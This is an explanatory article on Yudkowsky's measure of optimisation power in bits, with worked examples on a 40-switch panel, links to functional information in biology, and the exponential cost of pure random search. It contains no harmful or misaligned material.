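# Optimisation power in bits, and why pure random search needs exponentially many tries

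## Preference orderings, outcome spaces and bits

Optimisation power measures, in bits, how strongly a process has pushed events towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. It is based on the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the process reached. The process achieved very little if that fraction is half, and a good deal more if it is one in a million. The process can be an engineer, a chess player, a computer program or natural selection, since the measure depends only on the result and not on how it was reached.

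Optimisation power measures how much searching or steering it took for a process to reach a very good result. It depends on how rare such results are when nobody is steering, because good results are sometimes common. A passenger who finds a free seat on an empty train, for example, has a good outcome but did nothing to earn it. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), a blog post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky builds the measure from a ranking of the outcomes and a way to quantify the size of any group of outcomes relative to the whole.

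### Ranking the outcomes

A preference ordering is a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. As *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) explains, the ordering must be total, meaning that for any two outcomes, either one ranks above the other or they tie. It must also be transitive, so that if A ranks below B, and B below C, then A ranks below C. There can be any number of ties.

Totality matters because judging a result requires sorting every other outcome into "at least as good" or "worse", and an outcome that can't be compared with the result fits in neither group. People in everyday life often have no complete ranking of their options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and they get by without one. Transitivity can fail too. In another post, *Optimization*, Yudkowsky mentions a case from evolutionary biology in which one variant of a gene can displace a second,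 the second can displace a third, and the third can displace the first. No variant in such a cycle ranks highest, and he declines to call a system optimising if it merely goes round the cycle.

A preference ordering can describe a system that has no mind. For example, a ball rolling down a hill moves steadily up an ordering in which lower positions count as better. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a short introduction to the mathematics of such orderings, treats the ball as a case of optimisation without any experience of liking the result.

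A preference ordering doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Economists have argued over whether anyone needs that information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hicks and Allen wanted in 1934 to expel cardinal utility (utility that comes in amounts) from economics, while Ramsey in 1926 and von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944 devised ways to represent the strength of preferences in numbers. The missing information matters when a decision involves risk. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *seq rerun aiming at the target* gives the example of a satellite project with three outcomes: a launch is best, scrapping the project is middling, and a botched launch is worst. The ranking alone can't settle whether to go ahead, because that depends on how much worse the botched launch would be.

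Optimisation power does not use these amounts, so it can be applied where nobody could defend a particular set of numbers. *Order-theoretic optimization* notes that a ranking alone is enough to tell whether a system is moving upwards, but usually not whether it is optimising more strongly than another system. That comparison needs further structure, and Yudkowsky uses probability.

### The space of outcomes and its baseline

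The outcome space is the set of all possible outcomes, and it is often very large. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* uses the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Almost none of the ways of arranging those atoms would make a vehicle. Most of the arrangements that do would serve a driver less well than the Corolla. For example, shuffling the parts of the air conditioner usually produces a car without a working air conditioner. A few arrangements would make a faster or safer car, so the Corolla is not the best possible, but only a minute fraction of the space is at least as good.

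The target set of an outcome is the set of all outcomes at least as good as it, including the outcome itself. For the Corolla, the target set contains every arrangement of the atoms that a driver would rank equal to or above the Corolla, including the better cars that Toyota did not build.

Describing how small a target set is requires a measure, which is a rule that gives each part of the space a size. A measure that gives the whole space a size of one is a probability distribution. If there are finitely many outcomes and all are equally likely, the distribution is uniform, and a set's probability is the number of outcomes in it divided by the number in the whole space. Counting outcomes this way can give the wrong probability when some are more likely than others. For example, two dice can show eleven different totals, but the chance of a twelve is 1 in 36, not 1 in 11.

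Optimisation power is measured against a baseline distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome when nothing is optimising. Somebody has to choose this baseline. The choice is far from obvious for a car or a living cell, but it is easy for dice, coins and switches, so they are good first examples.

### Halvings

Given an ordering and a baseline, the size of a target set is a single number between zero and one. In interesting cases, it is very small. Yudkowsky remarks that a trillion random reshufflings of the letters in a book would be nowhere near enough to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Such small fractions are awkward to write down or compare, so he takes logarithms.

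The base-two logarithm of a number is how many times one must double 1 to reach it. Three doublings give 8, so the base-two logarithm of 8 is 3. Ten doublings give 1,024, and twenty give 1,048,576. The logarithm is also how many times one must halve the number to get back to 1, and a bit is one halving of the possibilities.

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes, ranked from worst to best without ties. Landing in the top four counts as one bit of optimisation power, landing in the top two counts as two bits, and hitting the single best outcome counts as three. Optimisation power is the number of halvings that shrink the whole space to the size of the target set, or −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where *p* is the baseline probability of the target set. The number need not be whole, so a target of one in ten comes to about 3.3 bits. *Optimization* gives the example of an optimiser with 20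 bits of power, which can hit a target of one in a million.

The smallest case is a single switch, such as one Yudkowsky imagines that decides whether the world survives. Nobody knows which way it is set, but an operation can force it into the right position. This reduces two possibilities to one, so the operation is worth one bit. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy (roughly, the disorder) removed from the switch has to go somewhere else, for instance into a photon of waste heat. Nobody cares about the photon's state, so the ranking covers only the switch, and the world can improve by that ranking while its total physical entropy does not fall.

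### Forty switches

A searcher faces a panel of 40 such switches, each with one right and one wrong position, and does not know which is which. An outcome is a complete setting of the panel. Each added switch doubles the number of settings, so there are 2<sup>40</sup>, or 1,099,511,627,776 (about 1.1 trillion). In the baseline, a fair coin flip decides the position of each switch, so all settings are equally likely. Exactly one setting has every switch right.

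There are two natural ways to score the panel, and they give two different preference orderings over the same space.

One ordering ranks settings by how many switches are right. Scores then run from 0 to 40, and most settings tie with many others. Only one setting scores 40. Another 40 settings score 39, because the one mistake can be in any of 40 places, and 780 settings score 38. The largest group, nearly 138 billion settings or an eighth of the total, has exactly 20 switches right. Setting the switches by coin toss gives a score between 14 and 26 about 96 times in 100. The *Draft* gives a smaller example of the same kind, with three coins ranked by the number of heads, where the eight possible sequences fall into groups of one, three, three and one.

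The other way to rank the settings is pass or fail. Only the setting with all 40 switches right passes, so a panel with 39 right ranks no higher than a panel with none.

Both kinds of ordering occur outside puzzles. The *Draft* describes a space probe that rolls down the side of a crater, where any extra depth is an improvement, and a rocket that has to bring samples back from another planet. For the rocket, nearly all outcomes in which the samples are not safely on Earth are equally bad.

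The fully correct setting ranks first, with no ties, in both orderings. Its target set contains only itself, so reaching it is worth 40 bits whichever way one scores the panel. How much a searcher can learn along the way depends on the feedback it gets. A try is one candidate that the searcher generates and evaluates. Under pass-or-fail feedback, a try reveals only whether the candidate lies in the target set. Graded feedback also ranks the candidates that miss, so the searcher can tell that 31 right is better than 30. Feedback can be graded even when the preference is pass-or-fail. For example, a safecracker wants only the open door but may still feel each wheel of the lock click into place.

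### Two ways of searching

Pure random search draws candidates independently from the baseline distribution and uses no result to choose the next one. On the panel, the searcher tosses 40 coins, sets the switches accordingly, reads the score and tosses all 40 coins again. The searcher does this whether the last setting had 39 switches right or 12. The searcher also does not rule out settings that have failed, so the same wrong setting can come up twice.

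Cumulative selection means keeping good candidates and varying them to generate the next ones. In the simplest version on the panel, the searcher starts with a random setting, flips one switch and reads the score. The searcher leaves the switch in its new position if the score rises, and puts it back and tries a different one if the score falls. The searcher can still choose each switch at random, but no longer randomises the whole panel on every try.

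Yudkowsky draws the same contrast using the history of the universe in a November 2008 essay, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Before life began, he writes, some stars burned longer or brighter than others, but their success did not affect what the next star would be like. Then came the first replicator, a molecule or set of chemicals that copied itself. Some of the copies contained errors, and the few errors that copied themselves better than the original became the starting points for further errors. He admits that the earlier universe was not quite a series of independent draws, since stars made planets more likely and planets made pools of organic chemicals more likely. But nothing in that chain tested variations against a criterion and then started again from the best ones, and he reserves the word "search", in its cumulative sense, for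 processes that do.

### Where the ideas come from

Yudkowsky developed the measure in posts published on consecutive days in October 2008. *Belief in Intelligence* (25 October) discusses a chess game between Garry Kasparov and a weaker player, "Mr. G". A spectator who knows what Kasparov wants can be confident that the game will end in one of the immense number of positions that count as a win for him. The better the spectator thinks Kasparov is, the more probability they give to that class of positions. *Aiming at the Target* (26 October) generalises the chess case. Its main claim, as *Measuring Optimization Power* (27 October) restates it, is that believing a mind is powerful and knowing something of its preferences means predicting that the world will end up higher in the mind's preference ordering. The 27 October post then quantifies this prediction.

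The number itself is slightly older, since *Optimization* already gives the full calculation, including the logarithm, and a post of 25 September 2008 links to it. *Optimization* also answers an objection that Yudkowsky says he often hears from general audiences, that talk of astronomically unlikely arrangements sounds like creationism. He agrees with creationists that shaking a box of atoms will not produce a rabbit, but says they leave out natural selection, in which mutations arise by chance but their survival is not random.

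That reply belongs to an older line of writing on evolution, whose best-known statement is Richard Dawkins's *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). Dawkins distinguishes single-step selection from cumulative selection. His example of single-step selection, which Spiral Nature quotes, is waves sorting the pebbles on a beach by size. This produces order without a plan, but the pebbles are "sorted once and for all", and such sieving produces far less order than a living body has. In cumulative selection, the survivors of one round of sorting supply the material for the next. Each change is small enough to have happened by chance, given what came just before it, but the sequence as a whole is "anything but a chance process", in a passage that Athenarium's *The Blind Watchmaker* reproduces. Dawkins illustrated this with a small computer program that bred a phrase from random letters.

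Pure random search corresponds to single-step selection. The searcher can generate as many candidates as time allows and pick the best, but selection happens only once, and its result isn't used to generate new candidates.

Cumulative selection cannot start until there is something to keep and build on. *Reflections on Dawkins' The Blind Watchmaker*, a critical essay, emphasises Dawkins's admission that the process must have begun with a single-step chance event. This is a difficulty for accounts of the origin of life, because most arrangements of matter do not copy themselves. The panel of switches avoids it because any setting can be the first one, and under the counting score even a poor setting has a rank for the next try to beat.

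## Turning the rank of an outcome into bits

A setting's rank becomes a number of bits in four steps:

1. Take the outcome that the process reached.
2. Collect its target set.
3. Divide the number of outcomes in the target set by the number in the whole outcome space.
4. Take the base-two logarithm of that fraction and drop the minus sign.

If the space has *N* equally likely outcomes, and *M* of them are at least as good as the one reached, then

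optimisation power = −log<sub>2</sub>(*M*/*N*) = log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/*M*).

For example, reaching the second best of eight untied outcomes gives *M* = 2 and *N* = 8, so the optimisation power is 2 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post that compares several definitions, uses the same example.

If the outcomes are not equally likely, the baseline probability of the target set takes the place of *M*/*N*:

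optimisation power of *x* = −log<sub>2</sub> P(an outcome at least as good as *x*),

where P is the baseline distribution. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* recommends this form even where counting is possible, because the number then has a plain meaning. A result worth 2 bits is one that had a 1 in 4 chance of being equalled or beaten by default. A total of twelve on two dice, for example, is worth 5.2 bits, not the 3.5 that counting the eleven totals would give. People dispute which baseline is right in harder cases, but the arithmetic is the same for all of them.

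### Scoring the panel

Suppose the searcher stops with 30 of the 40 switches right, and the ordering ranks settings by the number right. The target set contains every setting with ten or fewer mistakes. There are 847,660,528 ways to place ten mistakes among 40 switches, 273,438,880 ways to place nine, and so on down to one way to make none. These add up to 1,221,246,132 settings, or about 1 in 900 of the whole space. Since log<sub>2</sub> 900 is 9.8, a setting with 30 right scores 9.8 bits, compared with 40 bits for the fully correct setting.

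| Switches right | Settings at least as good | Share of all settings | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,099,511,627,776 | all | 0 |
| 20 | about 619 billion | 56% | 0.8 |
| 25 | about 85 billion | 1 in 13 | 3.7 |
| 30 | about 1.2 billion | 1 in 900 | 9.8 |
| 35 | 760,099 | 1 in 1.4 million | 20.5 |
| 39 | 41 | 1 in 27 billion | 34.6 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 40 |

The bits rise faster as more switches are correct. Going from 20 right to 25 adds about 3 bits, while going from 35 to 40 adds almost 20. The last switch alone adds 5.4 bits, although a single switch has only two positions. This is because 41 settings are at least as good as a panel with 39 right, namely the 40 with one mistake and the one with none, and correcting the mistake cuts the 41 down to one.

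A panel with 39 right scores 34.6 bits when settings are ranked by the number right, but zero bits under the pass-or-fail ordering, because there every setting except the fully correct one ties for last place.

### Ties, the worst outcome and continuous spaces

Outcomes that tie with the result belong to its target set. If only strictly better outcomes counted, the best outcome would have an empty target set, and its score would be undefined because zero has no logarithm. Including ties also means that a process gets no bits for choosing between equally ranked outcomes, so if all outcomes tie, they all score zero.

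The worst outcome scores zero because its target set, the outcomes at least as good as it, is the whole space. Its share is therefore 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. No outcome can score lower, and with *N* equally likely outcomes none can score above log<sub>2</sub> *N*.

The worst possible result therefore scores zero, while doing nothing, which amounts to a random draw, usually scores a little more by luck. With eight untied outcomes, a random draw scores 1.1 bits on average, and a panel that coin tosses have set to 20 right scores 0.8. Random draws seldom score much higher, because the chance that an unoptimised draw scores *b* bits or more is at most 1 in 2<sup>*b*</sup>. The outcomes that score at least *b* bits together make up the target set of the worst outcome among them. Since that outcome itself scores at least *b* bits, its target set has a probability of at most 1 in 2<sup>*b*</sup>.

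In a continuous space, we can't count the outcomes, so we use the probability of doing at least as well. Suppose a dart is equally likely to land anywhere along a line one metre long, and landing further to the right is better. The probability of hitting any exact point is zero, but the score depends on the whole stretch of line at or beyond the dart. If the dart lands 75 centimetres from the left-hand end, that stretch is a quarter of the line, so the dart scores 2 bits. The score grows without limit as the dart gets closer to the right-hand end.

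### When bits add

The probabilities of independent requirements multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the bits add. If a searcher must get two separate panels fully right, the result counts as 40 + 40 = 80 bits. If each panel needs at least 30 right, the chance is 1 in 900 times 1 in 900, or about 1 in 810,000, and the result counts as 19.6 bits, twice the 9.8 bits for one panel.

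Independence matters here. If two switches share a wire and always take the same position, getting both right is worth one bit, not two.

Bits can also fail to add when the parts are independent, because the ordering of the combined outcomes may not require each part to do well. Suppose we flip two fair coins, and heads is better than tails for each, so a head is worth 1 bit and a tail is worth 0. If the first coin lands heads and the second tails, the separate scores add up to 1 bit. But if the ordering ranks pairs by their number of heads, head-tail ties with tail-head, and only tail-tail is worse. Three of the four pairs are therefore at least as good as head-tail, so it scores log<sub>2</sub>(4/3), or about 0.4 bits.

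The same thing happens on the panels. Getting at least 30 switches right on each of two panels is worth 19.6 bits, but getting at least 60 right out of the combined 80 is worth only 17.8, because 35 on one panel and 25 on the other also meets the combined target. Getting 30 named switches right on one panel is worth 30 bits, while getting any 30 right is worth 9.8.

If two parts are independent and improving one never lowers the rank of the combination, the combination's score is at most the sum of the parts' scores. This is because the combined target set includes every combination in which both parts do at least as well as they did. Any other combinations in the set can only lower the score.

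When an action can lead to several outcomes, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores it by their average bits, weighted by probability. Suppose an action gets all 40 switches right a quarter of the time and all 40 wrong otherwise. It averages 10 bits, slightly more than an action that always gets 30 right. But a ranking of outcomes alone doesn't determine whether the gamble is better, and averaging treats bits as if they measured how much better one outcome is than another.

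### Surprise and entropy

*Measuring Optimization Power* interprets the number as how surprised an observer would be by the result if they assumed that nothing was optimising. In information theory, the surprise of an event with probability *p* is −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. Here the event is getting an outcome at least this good. Using the exact outcome wouldn't work, because 40 coin tosses are equally likely to produce any setting of the panel, so a useless setting would be as surprising as a perfect one, at 40 bits. Whether a surprisingly good result is evidence of an optimiser is a separate, disputed question.

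Yudkowsky also describes the number as negentropy (negative entropy) relative to a preference ordering. The entropy of a set of equally likely outcomes is the base-two logarithm of how many there are. The set of all panel settings has 40 bits of entropy, and the set of those with at least 30 right has 30.2. The difference, 9.8 bits, is the optimisation power of getting 30 right.

In Yudkowsky's example of the switch and the photon of waste heat, the operation moves uncertainty from something people care about to something they don't. He points out that the second law would rule out optimisation if people's preferences did not separate the variables they care about from everything else.

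Subtracting entropies gives the right answer only if the baseline is uniform. Suppose a system, left alone, ends up in one particular bad state 90% of the time and otherwise in one of 1,024 good states, which are equally good and equally likely. Reaching a good state has a baseline probability of 1 in 10, so it is worth 3.3 bits. But the baseline has an entropy of only about 1.5 bits, and the good states have an entropy of 10. Subtracting the second from the first gives about −8.5 bits, because steering the system into the good states makes its exact state harder to predict.

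For any baseline, the optimisation power equals a KL divergence, which measures in bits how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If an observer learns only that the outcome lies in a target set of probability *p*, they rule out the rest and multiply the probability of each remaining outcome by 1/*p*. KL divergence is the average base-2 logarithm of that factor. The factor is the same for every remaining outcome, so the average is log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*), which is the optimisation power.

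### The length of a message

A sender needs 40 bits to tell someone how a panel is set, one for each switch. Suppose both people know the correct setting, and know that the panel matches it on at least 30 switches. They can number the 1.2 billion settings that remain, and the sender can then send only the panel's number, which takes 30.2 bits (or 31 in whole binary digits). The message is 9.8 bits shorter, which is again the optimisation power.

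This saving does not count the bits needed to tell the receiver what the ordering is. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could know that a random-looking string of 30 coin flips was not the string some mind wanted. He compares the problem to minimum message length, a version of Occam's razor that favours the explanation giving the shortest total message, including the explanation itself. Specifying an arbitrary string of 30 flips as the goal takes about 30 bits, and knowing the goal then saves 30, so the message gets no shorter. Describing a system by its goals is worthwhile only if the goals are short to state compared with the events they help to predict.

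John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connects optimisation with messages in another way. He starts from a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, rather than from a ranking alone. He converts the utilities into a probability distribution that makes better outcomes more likely. An efficient code gives likely outcomes shorter code words, using −log<sub>2</sub> *q* bits for an outcome of probability *q*. If each probability is proportional to 2 raised to the power of the utility, one extra unit of utility makes the code word one bit shorter. Maximising expected utility is therefore the same as minimising the average length of the code word.

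As Leon Lang explains in a comment on the post, the average code length is the entropy of the actual outcomes plus the KL divergence between their distribution and the one behind the code. If the entropy is fixed, maximising utility means making the distribution of outcomes as close as possible to the code's distribution.

Unlike the bits of the rank formula, the bits in this construction depend on the scale of the utilities. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities in the code are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and their code words take 0.8, 1.8 and 2.8 bits. Doubling all the utilities leaves the same preferences, even over gambles, but the lengths become 0.4, 2.4 and 4.4, so the gap between best and worst grows from 2 bits to 4. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes this objection in general terms, since the extra bits one action has over another are just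 its extra expected utility under a different name. The rank formula gives the three outcomes 1.6, 0.6 and 0 bits in both cases.

A commenter called localdeity objects to the title of Wentworth's post with another example. The world has 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, and someone hates a random quarter of them and likes the rest equally. Steering the world into a liked state only reduces the bits needed to specify it from 100 to 99.58, however strongly the person feels about the difference. The rank formula gives the same saving of 0.42 bits, but Wentworth's code can give a different one. If liked states have one more unit of utility than hated ones, his code saves a quarter of a bit on average, and if they have 100 more units, it saves 25 bits on average. The example is therefore a reason not to read his result as a claim about how far optimisation shrinks the set of possible states, but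 it doesn't refute the mathematical equivalence.

### Measures of the same kind in biology

The counting formula appeared in biology before Yudkowsky's posts. Jack Szostak introduced "functional information" in 2003 to compare how well different biological molecules perform a task. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007) defines it as −log<sub>2</sub> of the fraction of all configurations that perform a given function at least to a given degree. One example is a ten-letter message reporting a fire on the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. Perhaps 1,000 of the 141 trillion possible strings, such as FIREONMAIN, would bring the fire brigade quickly to roughly the right place. That comes to 37 bits, though the paper gives about 36. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023) proposes functional information as the basic quantity for evolving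 systems, comparable to mass or energy in other natural laws.

The biologists Joel Peck and David Waxman apply the idea to whole organisms. In *What is adaptation and how should it be measured?* (2018), they measure adaptation as log<sub>2</sub>(Ω/*Q*), where Ω is the number of possible types of organism and *Q* is the number at least as fit as the observed type, including that type. Fitness means expected reproductive success at a particular place and time. The measure is Yudkowsky's counting formula with fitness as the preference ordering and all types equally likely in the baseline.

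Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, explain why a simpler method can be badly wrong. It counts the sites in a genome where a change would reduce fitness, and assigns each two bits because DNA has four letters. They consider a model in which the effect of every site depends on every other. A population with 5 million sites soon gets stuck on a genome that any single change would make less fit. The simpler method assigns this genome 10 million bits, although selection has shaped almost none of its sequence. The genome is fitter than its 15 million one-step neighbours. If fitness values in such a model are independent random draws, that makes it roughly the best of 15 million, for which the rank formula gives only around 24 bits.

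The 2025 paper also introduces "reproductive information", a saving in message length. Peck and Waxman list binary code words from the shortest up (0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and so on) and assign one to each type of organism. An assignment is optimal if the fittest types get the shortest words. Reproductive information is the average length of an organism's code word over all possible assignments, minus the average over the optimal ones.

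Reproductive information is close to the rank formula but doesn't equal it. With eight types of different fitness, the code words have one, one, two, two, two, two, three and three digits, an average of two. The fittest type has a one-digit word, so it scores 1 bit, while the rank formula gives it 3. The least fit has a three-digit word, so it scores −1, while the rank formula gives it 0. If the panel's settings were types of organism whose fitness was their number of correct switches, the fully correct setting would score 37 bits instead of 40, and one with 30 correct switches would score 9.0 instead of 9.8.

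Peck and Waxman prove that the two numbers always differ by less than 4 bits. They expect real organisms to have thousands of bits or more, so the difference hardly matters there, and they recommend the rank formula as a convenient approximation. The choice matters a great deal for small spaces. The 2018 measure is the one that matches Yudkowsky's.

For continuous traits, the score again depends on how we divide up the space. Peck and Waxman warn that measuring a plant's height can give a different answer from measuring the square root of its height. Suppose heights run from zero to one metre, taller is fitter, and a plant is 25 centimetres tall. If all heights are equally likely, three quarters of them are at least as good, and the plant scores about 0.4 bits. If all square roots are equally likely, only half are at least as good, and it scores 1 bit. Peck and Waxman think a later result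 of theirs offers a way round this.

Both the biologists and Yudkowsky describe their measures as a "gold standard", an ideal to compare practical methods against. In most real cases the measures aren't meant to be calculated, because the formula requires the rank of every alternative, including those that never existed. Even a stretch of DNA ten letters long has over a million possible sequences, and somebody would have to find out how fit each one is.

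## How many tries pure random search needs

To convert bits into a number of tries, we need only the probability that a single try lands in the target set, not the rank of every alternative. If reaching the target set is worth *b* bits, that probability is 1 in 2<sup>*b*</sup>, and it stays the same on every try because the draws are independent.

### The waiting time

Let *p* be the probability of success on one try, and *T* the average number of tries up to and including the first success. The searcher makes at least one try. With probability 1 − *p*, that try fails and the searcher is back at the start, needing another *T* tries on average. So *T* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*T*, which gives *T* = 1/*p*, or 2<sup>*b*</sup>.

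The wait varies a lot around this average, so it also helps to know how many tries give a particular chance of success. The chance that *n* tries all miss is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2022), in *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence*, solve for the number of tries that brings the risk of complete failure down to a chosen level γ:

*n* = ln γ / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −ln γ / *p*,

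where ln is the natural logarithm and any fraction of a try counts as a whole one. The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. An even chance of success takes about 0.69 × 2<sup>*b*</sup> tries, a 95% chance about 3 × 2<sup>*b*</sup>, and a 99% chance about 4.6 × 2<sup>*b*</sup>. The average is higher than the median because some searches run very long. The calculation is an old one. Brooks (1958), in *A Discussion of Random Methods for Seeking Maxima*, used elementary probability to state exactly how many trials an experimenter needs.

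For the panel of 40 switches, the numbers are as follows.

| Switches right, at least | Bits | Average tries | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 95% chance | Average time at one try a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.7 | 13 | 9 | 38 | 13 seconds |
| 30 | 9.8 | 900 | 624 | 2,696 | 15 minutes |
| 35 | 20.5 | 1.4 million | 1.0 million | 4.3 million | 17 days |
| 39 | 34.6 | 27 billion | 19 billion | 80 billion | 850 years |
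| 40 | 40 | 1.1 trillion | 762 billion | 3.3 trillion | 35,000 years |

Past failures don't reduce the expected number of tries remaining. Someone who has already spent 35,000 years looking for the fully correct setting should expect to spend another 35,000. Graded feedback doesn't help either, because pure random search only checks whether each try succeeded.

### Repeats, budgets and parallel searchers

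Suppose the searcher avoids repeats by working through a list of all *N* settings. If exactly one setting is right, and it is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, the average number of tries falls from *N* to (*N* + 1)/2. This saves about half the tries, or one bit, but the search still takes 17,000 years on average.

The saving from avoiding repeats shrinks quickly as the number of winning candidates grows. If there are *M* winners, they split the losers on the list into *M* + 1 runs of equal average length, so finding the first winner takes (*N* + 1)/(*M* + 1) tries on average, compared with *N*/*M* when repeats can occur. For the 1.2 billion settings with at least 30 switches right, both formulas give about 900, because 900 random draws from a trillion settings will hardly ever include a repeat.

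For a fixed chance of success, doubling the number of tries adds one bit. A machine a thousand times as fast therefore gains only about 10 bits, and one a million times as fast gains about 20. On the panel, the million-fold machine would find the fully correct setting in 13 days on average, slightly less time than the original searcher needs to get 35 switches right.

A million searchers with a panel each would also take 13 days. The tries are independent, so it doesn't matter who makes them or in what order. Devroye and Krzyzak (2002), in *Random Search Under Additive Noise*, note that random search methods are easy to run in parallel because they ignore the past or store very little of it. But the million searchers still make 1.1 trillion tries between them. Working in parallel is useful when time is short, and no use when each try consumes money or material. (A quantum computer could reduce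 the number of steps itself, to roughly the square root.)

### Why hard goals have many bits

Most difficult goals consist of several requirements. If the requirements are independent, their bits add up and their numbers of tries multiply. A requirement that one candidate in ten meets adds 3.3 bits. Six such requirements add up to about 20 bits, or a million tries, and a seventh raises the number of tries to ten million.

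The number of tries also grows exponentially when the requirements are measurements. Suppose a designer has to set *d* quantities, each within a window that covers a fraction *e* of its range. A random try succeeds with probability *e*<sup>*d*</sup>, so hitting the target takes *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(1/*e*) bits of optimisation. If each window covers a tenth of the range, three quantities take a thousand tries on average, ten take ten billion, and twenty take 10<sup>20</sup>.

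If the goal is to get within a distance ε of the best point, the target is a ball instead of a box. In *d* dimensions, its volume is ε<sup>*d*</sup> times that of a ball of radius 1. Noonan and Zhigljavsky point out that this becomes very small as *d* grows. In a cube with sides of length 1, a ball of radius 0.1 corresponds to 7.9 bits in three dimensions, 31.9 in ten and 71.7 in twenty. These figures are too low in practice, because a random point in a high-dimensional cube usually lies close to a face, so part of the ball around it is outside the cube.

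Some search algorithms mix uniform random draws with cleverer guesses, because the random draws guarantee that the search will eventually reach any target. Noonan and Zhigljavsky show that this can take impractically many tries. A common recommendation is to make try number *j* a uniform draw with probability 1/*j*. For the ball of radius 0.1 in three dimensions, pure random search has a 90% chance of success after about 550 tries. If the clever guesses never hit the ball, the mixed algorithm needs about 10<sup>238</sup> tries for the same chance.

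Sometimes the goal is a small error rather than a particular target. For a class of functions, *Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* (2021) proves that the average error of the best of *N* random draws is at most a constant times *N*<sup>−2/*d*</sup>, where *d* is the number of dimensions. At that rate, reducing the error to a tenth takes about 32 times as many tries in three dimensions and 100,000 times as many in ten.

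### Selecting people or training them

John Wentworth's *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021) applies the same arithmetic to finding collaborators for very hard problems. Requiring above-median skill in mathematics takes one bit of selection. Requiring the same in another, independent skill adds a bit and doubles the number of people to test. Wentworth's deliberately fanciful example is a project to engineer a manticore, for which he might want 20 bits in the relevant biology alone. Testing everyone alive provides only about 34 bits, and it can't find anyone more skilled than the best person alive.

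He argues that training scales much better. Training someone in two independent skills takes the sum of the times for each, so the total time grows roughly in line with the number of skills, "assuming we're able to train them at all". He also thinks that schools and companies mostly select. One reason he suggests is that systematic training needs a test to show whether it works, and the same test can be used for selection, which is probably cheaper if the job needs only a few bits.

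The argument depends on skills being close to independent. Wentworth accepts that they are correlated, but he says the correlation is too weak to stop the exponential growth, and that only a correlation that rose rapidly as more skills were added could stop it. That last claim is too strong, because a constant correlation can also stop it. Suppose each skill is the sum of a general ability and a separate talent, all independent and drawn from the same normal distribution with mean zero. Any two skills then have a correlation of 0.5, however many skills there are. A person is above the median in all *k* skills exactly when every one of the *k* talents is greater than minus the general ability. Those *k* + 1 quantities are independent and have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the smallest, and the chance of being above the median in every skill is 1 in *k* + 1. With 20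 skills, one person in 21 qualifies, which is 4.4 bits of selection, compared with 20 bits if the skills were independent.

Skills may still be independent among people with the same general ability. If so, the number of tries still grows exponentially with the number of requirements once an employer has selected for ability, but the growth can be very slow. In this example, someone whose general ability is two standard deviations above average has a 98% chance of being above the median in any one skill, and meeting all 20 requirements takes another 0.7 bits. Weaker correlations or higher standards require more bits. The number needed in practice depends on how strongly the rare skills in question are correlated, and Wentworth gives no data on that.

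Commenters on the post also pointed out that people select themselves. Most people never apply for a job they couldn't do, and some spend years learning the combination of skills an employer is known to want, so the employer tests a small and unusually good group. Others noted that many candidates can sit a test at the same time, while training usually takes individual attention. Both points make selection easier, but the number of people alive still limits what it can achieve.

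The claim that training effort grows linearly is weaker when someone needs great depth in one skill. Going from the top 3% to the top 0.1% may take much more than twice the work of reaching the top 3%. How much training achieves is also uncertain. A later reviewer of the post writes that rationality training worked mostly by selection, though the reviewer credits it with some useful life skills. The reviewer suggests selecting for the one property that is hard to teach and training the rest, which would require only a few bits of selection.

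### What a given number of tries buys

The reverse problem is to find how many bits of optimisation the best result of a fixed number of tries, *N*, will achieve on average.

If ties are rare enough to ignore, a tenth of all draws land in the best tenth of outcomes, a hundredth in the best hundredth, and so on. The baseline probability of a draw's target set is therefore equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Minus the natural logarithm of this probability follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The lifetime of a light bulb follows the same distribution if the bulb is equally likely to fail at any moment, however old it is. The best draw has the largest of these values, so it corresponds to the bulb that lasts longest.

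Suppose *N* such bulbs are switched on together. While all *N* are burning, the first failure comes after 1/*N* of a lifetime on average. The next comes 1/(*N* − 1) later, and so on, until the last bulb burns alone for an average of one full lifetime. The longest life therefore averages

*H*<sub>*N*</sub> = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*.

Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits, so the expected optimisation power of the best of *N* draws is *H*<sub>*N*</sub>/ln 2. For 1,024 draws, it is 10.8 bits. For large *N*, the formula is very close to log<sub>2</sub> *N* + 0.83. For ten billion people it gives about 34 bits, which matches Wentworth's figure, while log<sub>2</sub> of ten billion is 33.2.

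A single draw scores 1.44 bits on average through luck alone, without any selection. A random draw from eight outcomes likewise averaged 1.1 bits, and the average is slightly higher here because there are more outcomes.

Individual searches vary around the average. According to Devroye and Krzyzak, for large *N*, the fraction of outcomes at least as good as the best draw is about *E*/*N*, where *E* is an exponentially distributed random number with mean 1. By this formula, the best of 1,024 draws scores between 8.4 and 14.3 bits in nine searches out of ten. The result holds for any problem without ties, and Devroye and Krzyzak call this universality "both appealing and limiting".

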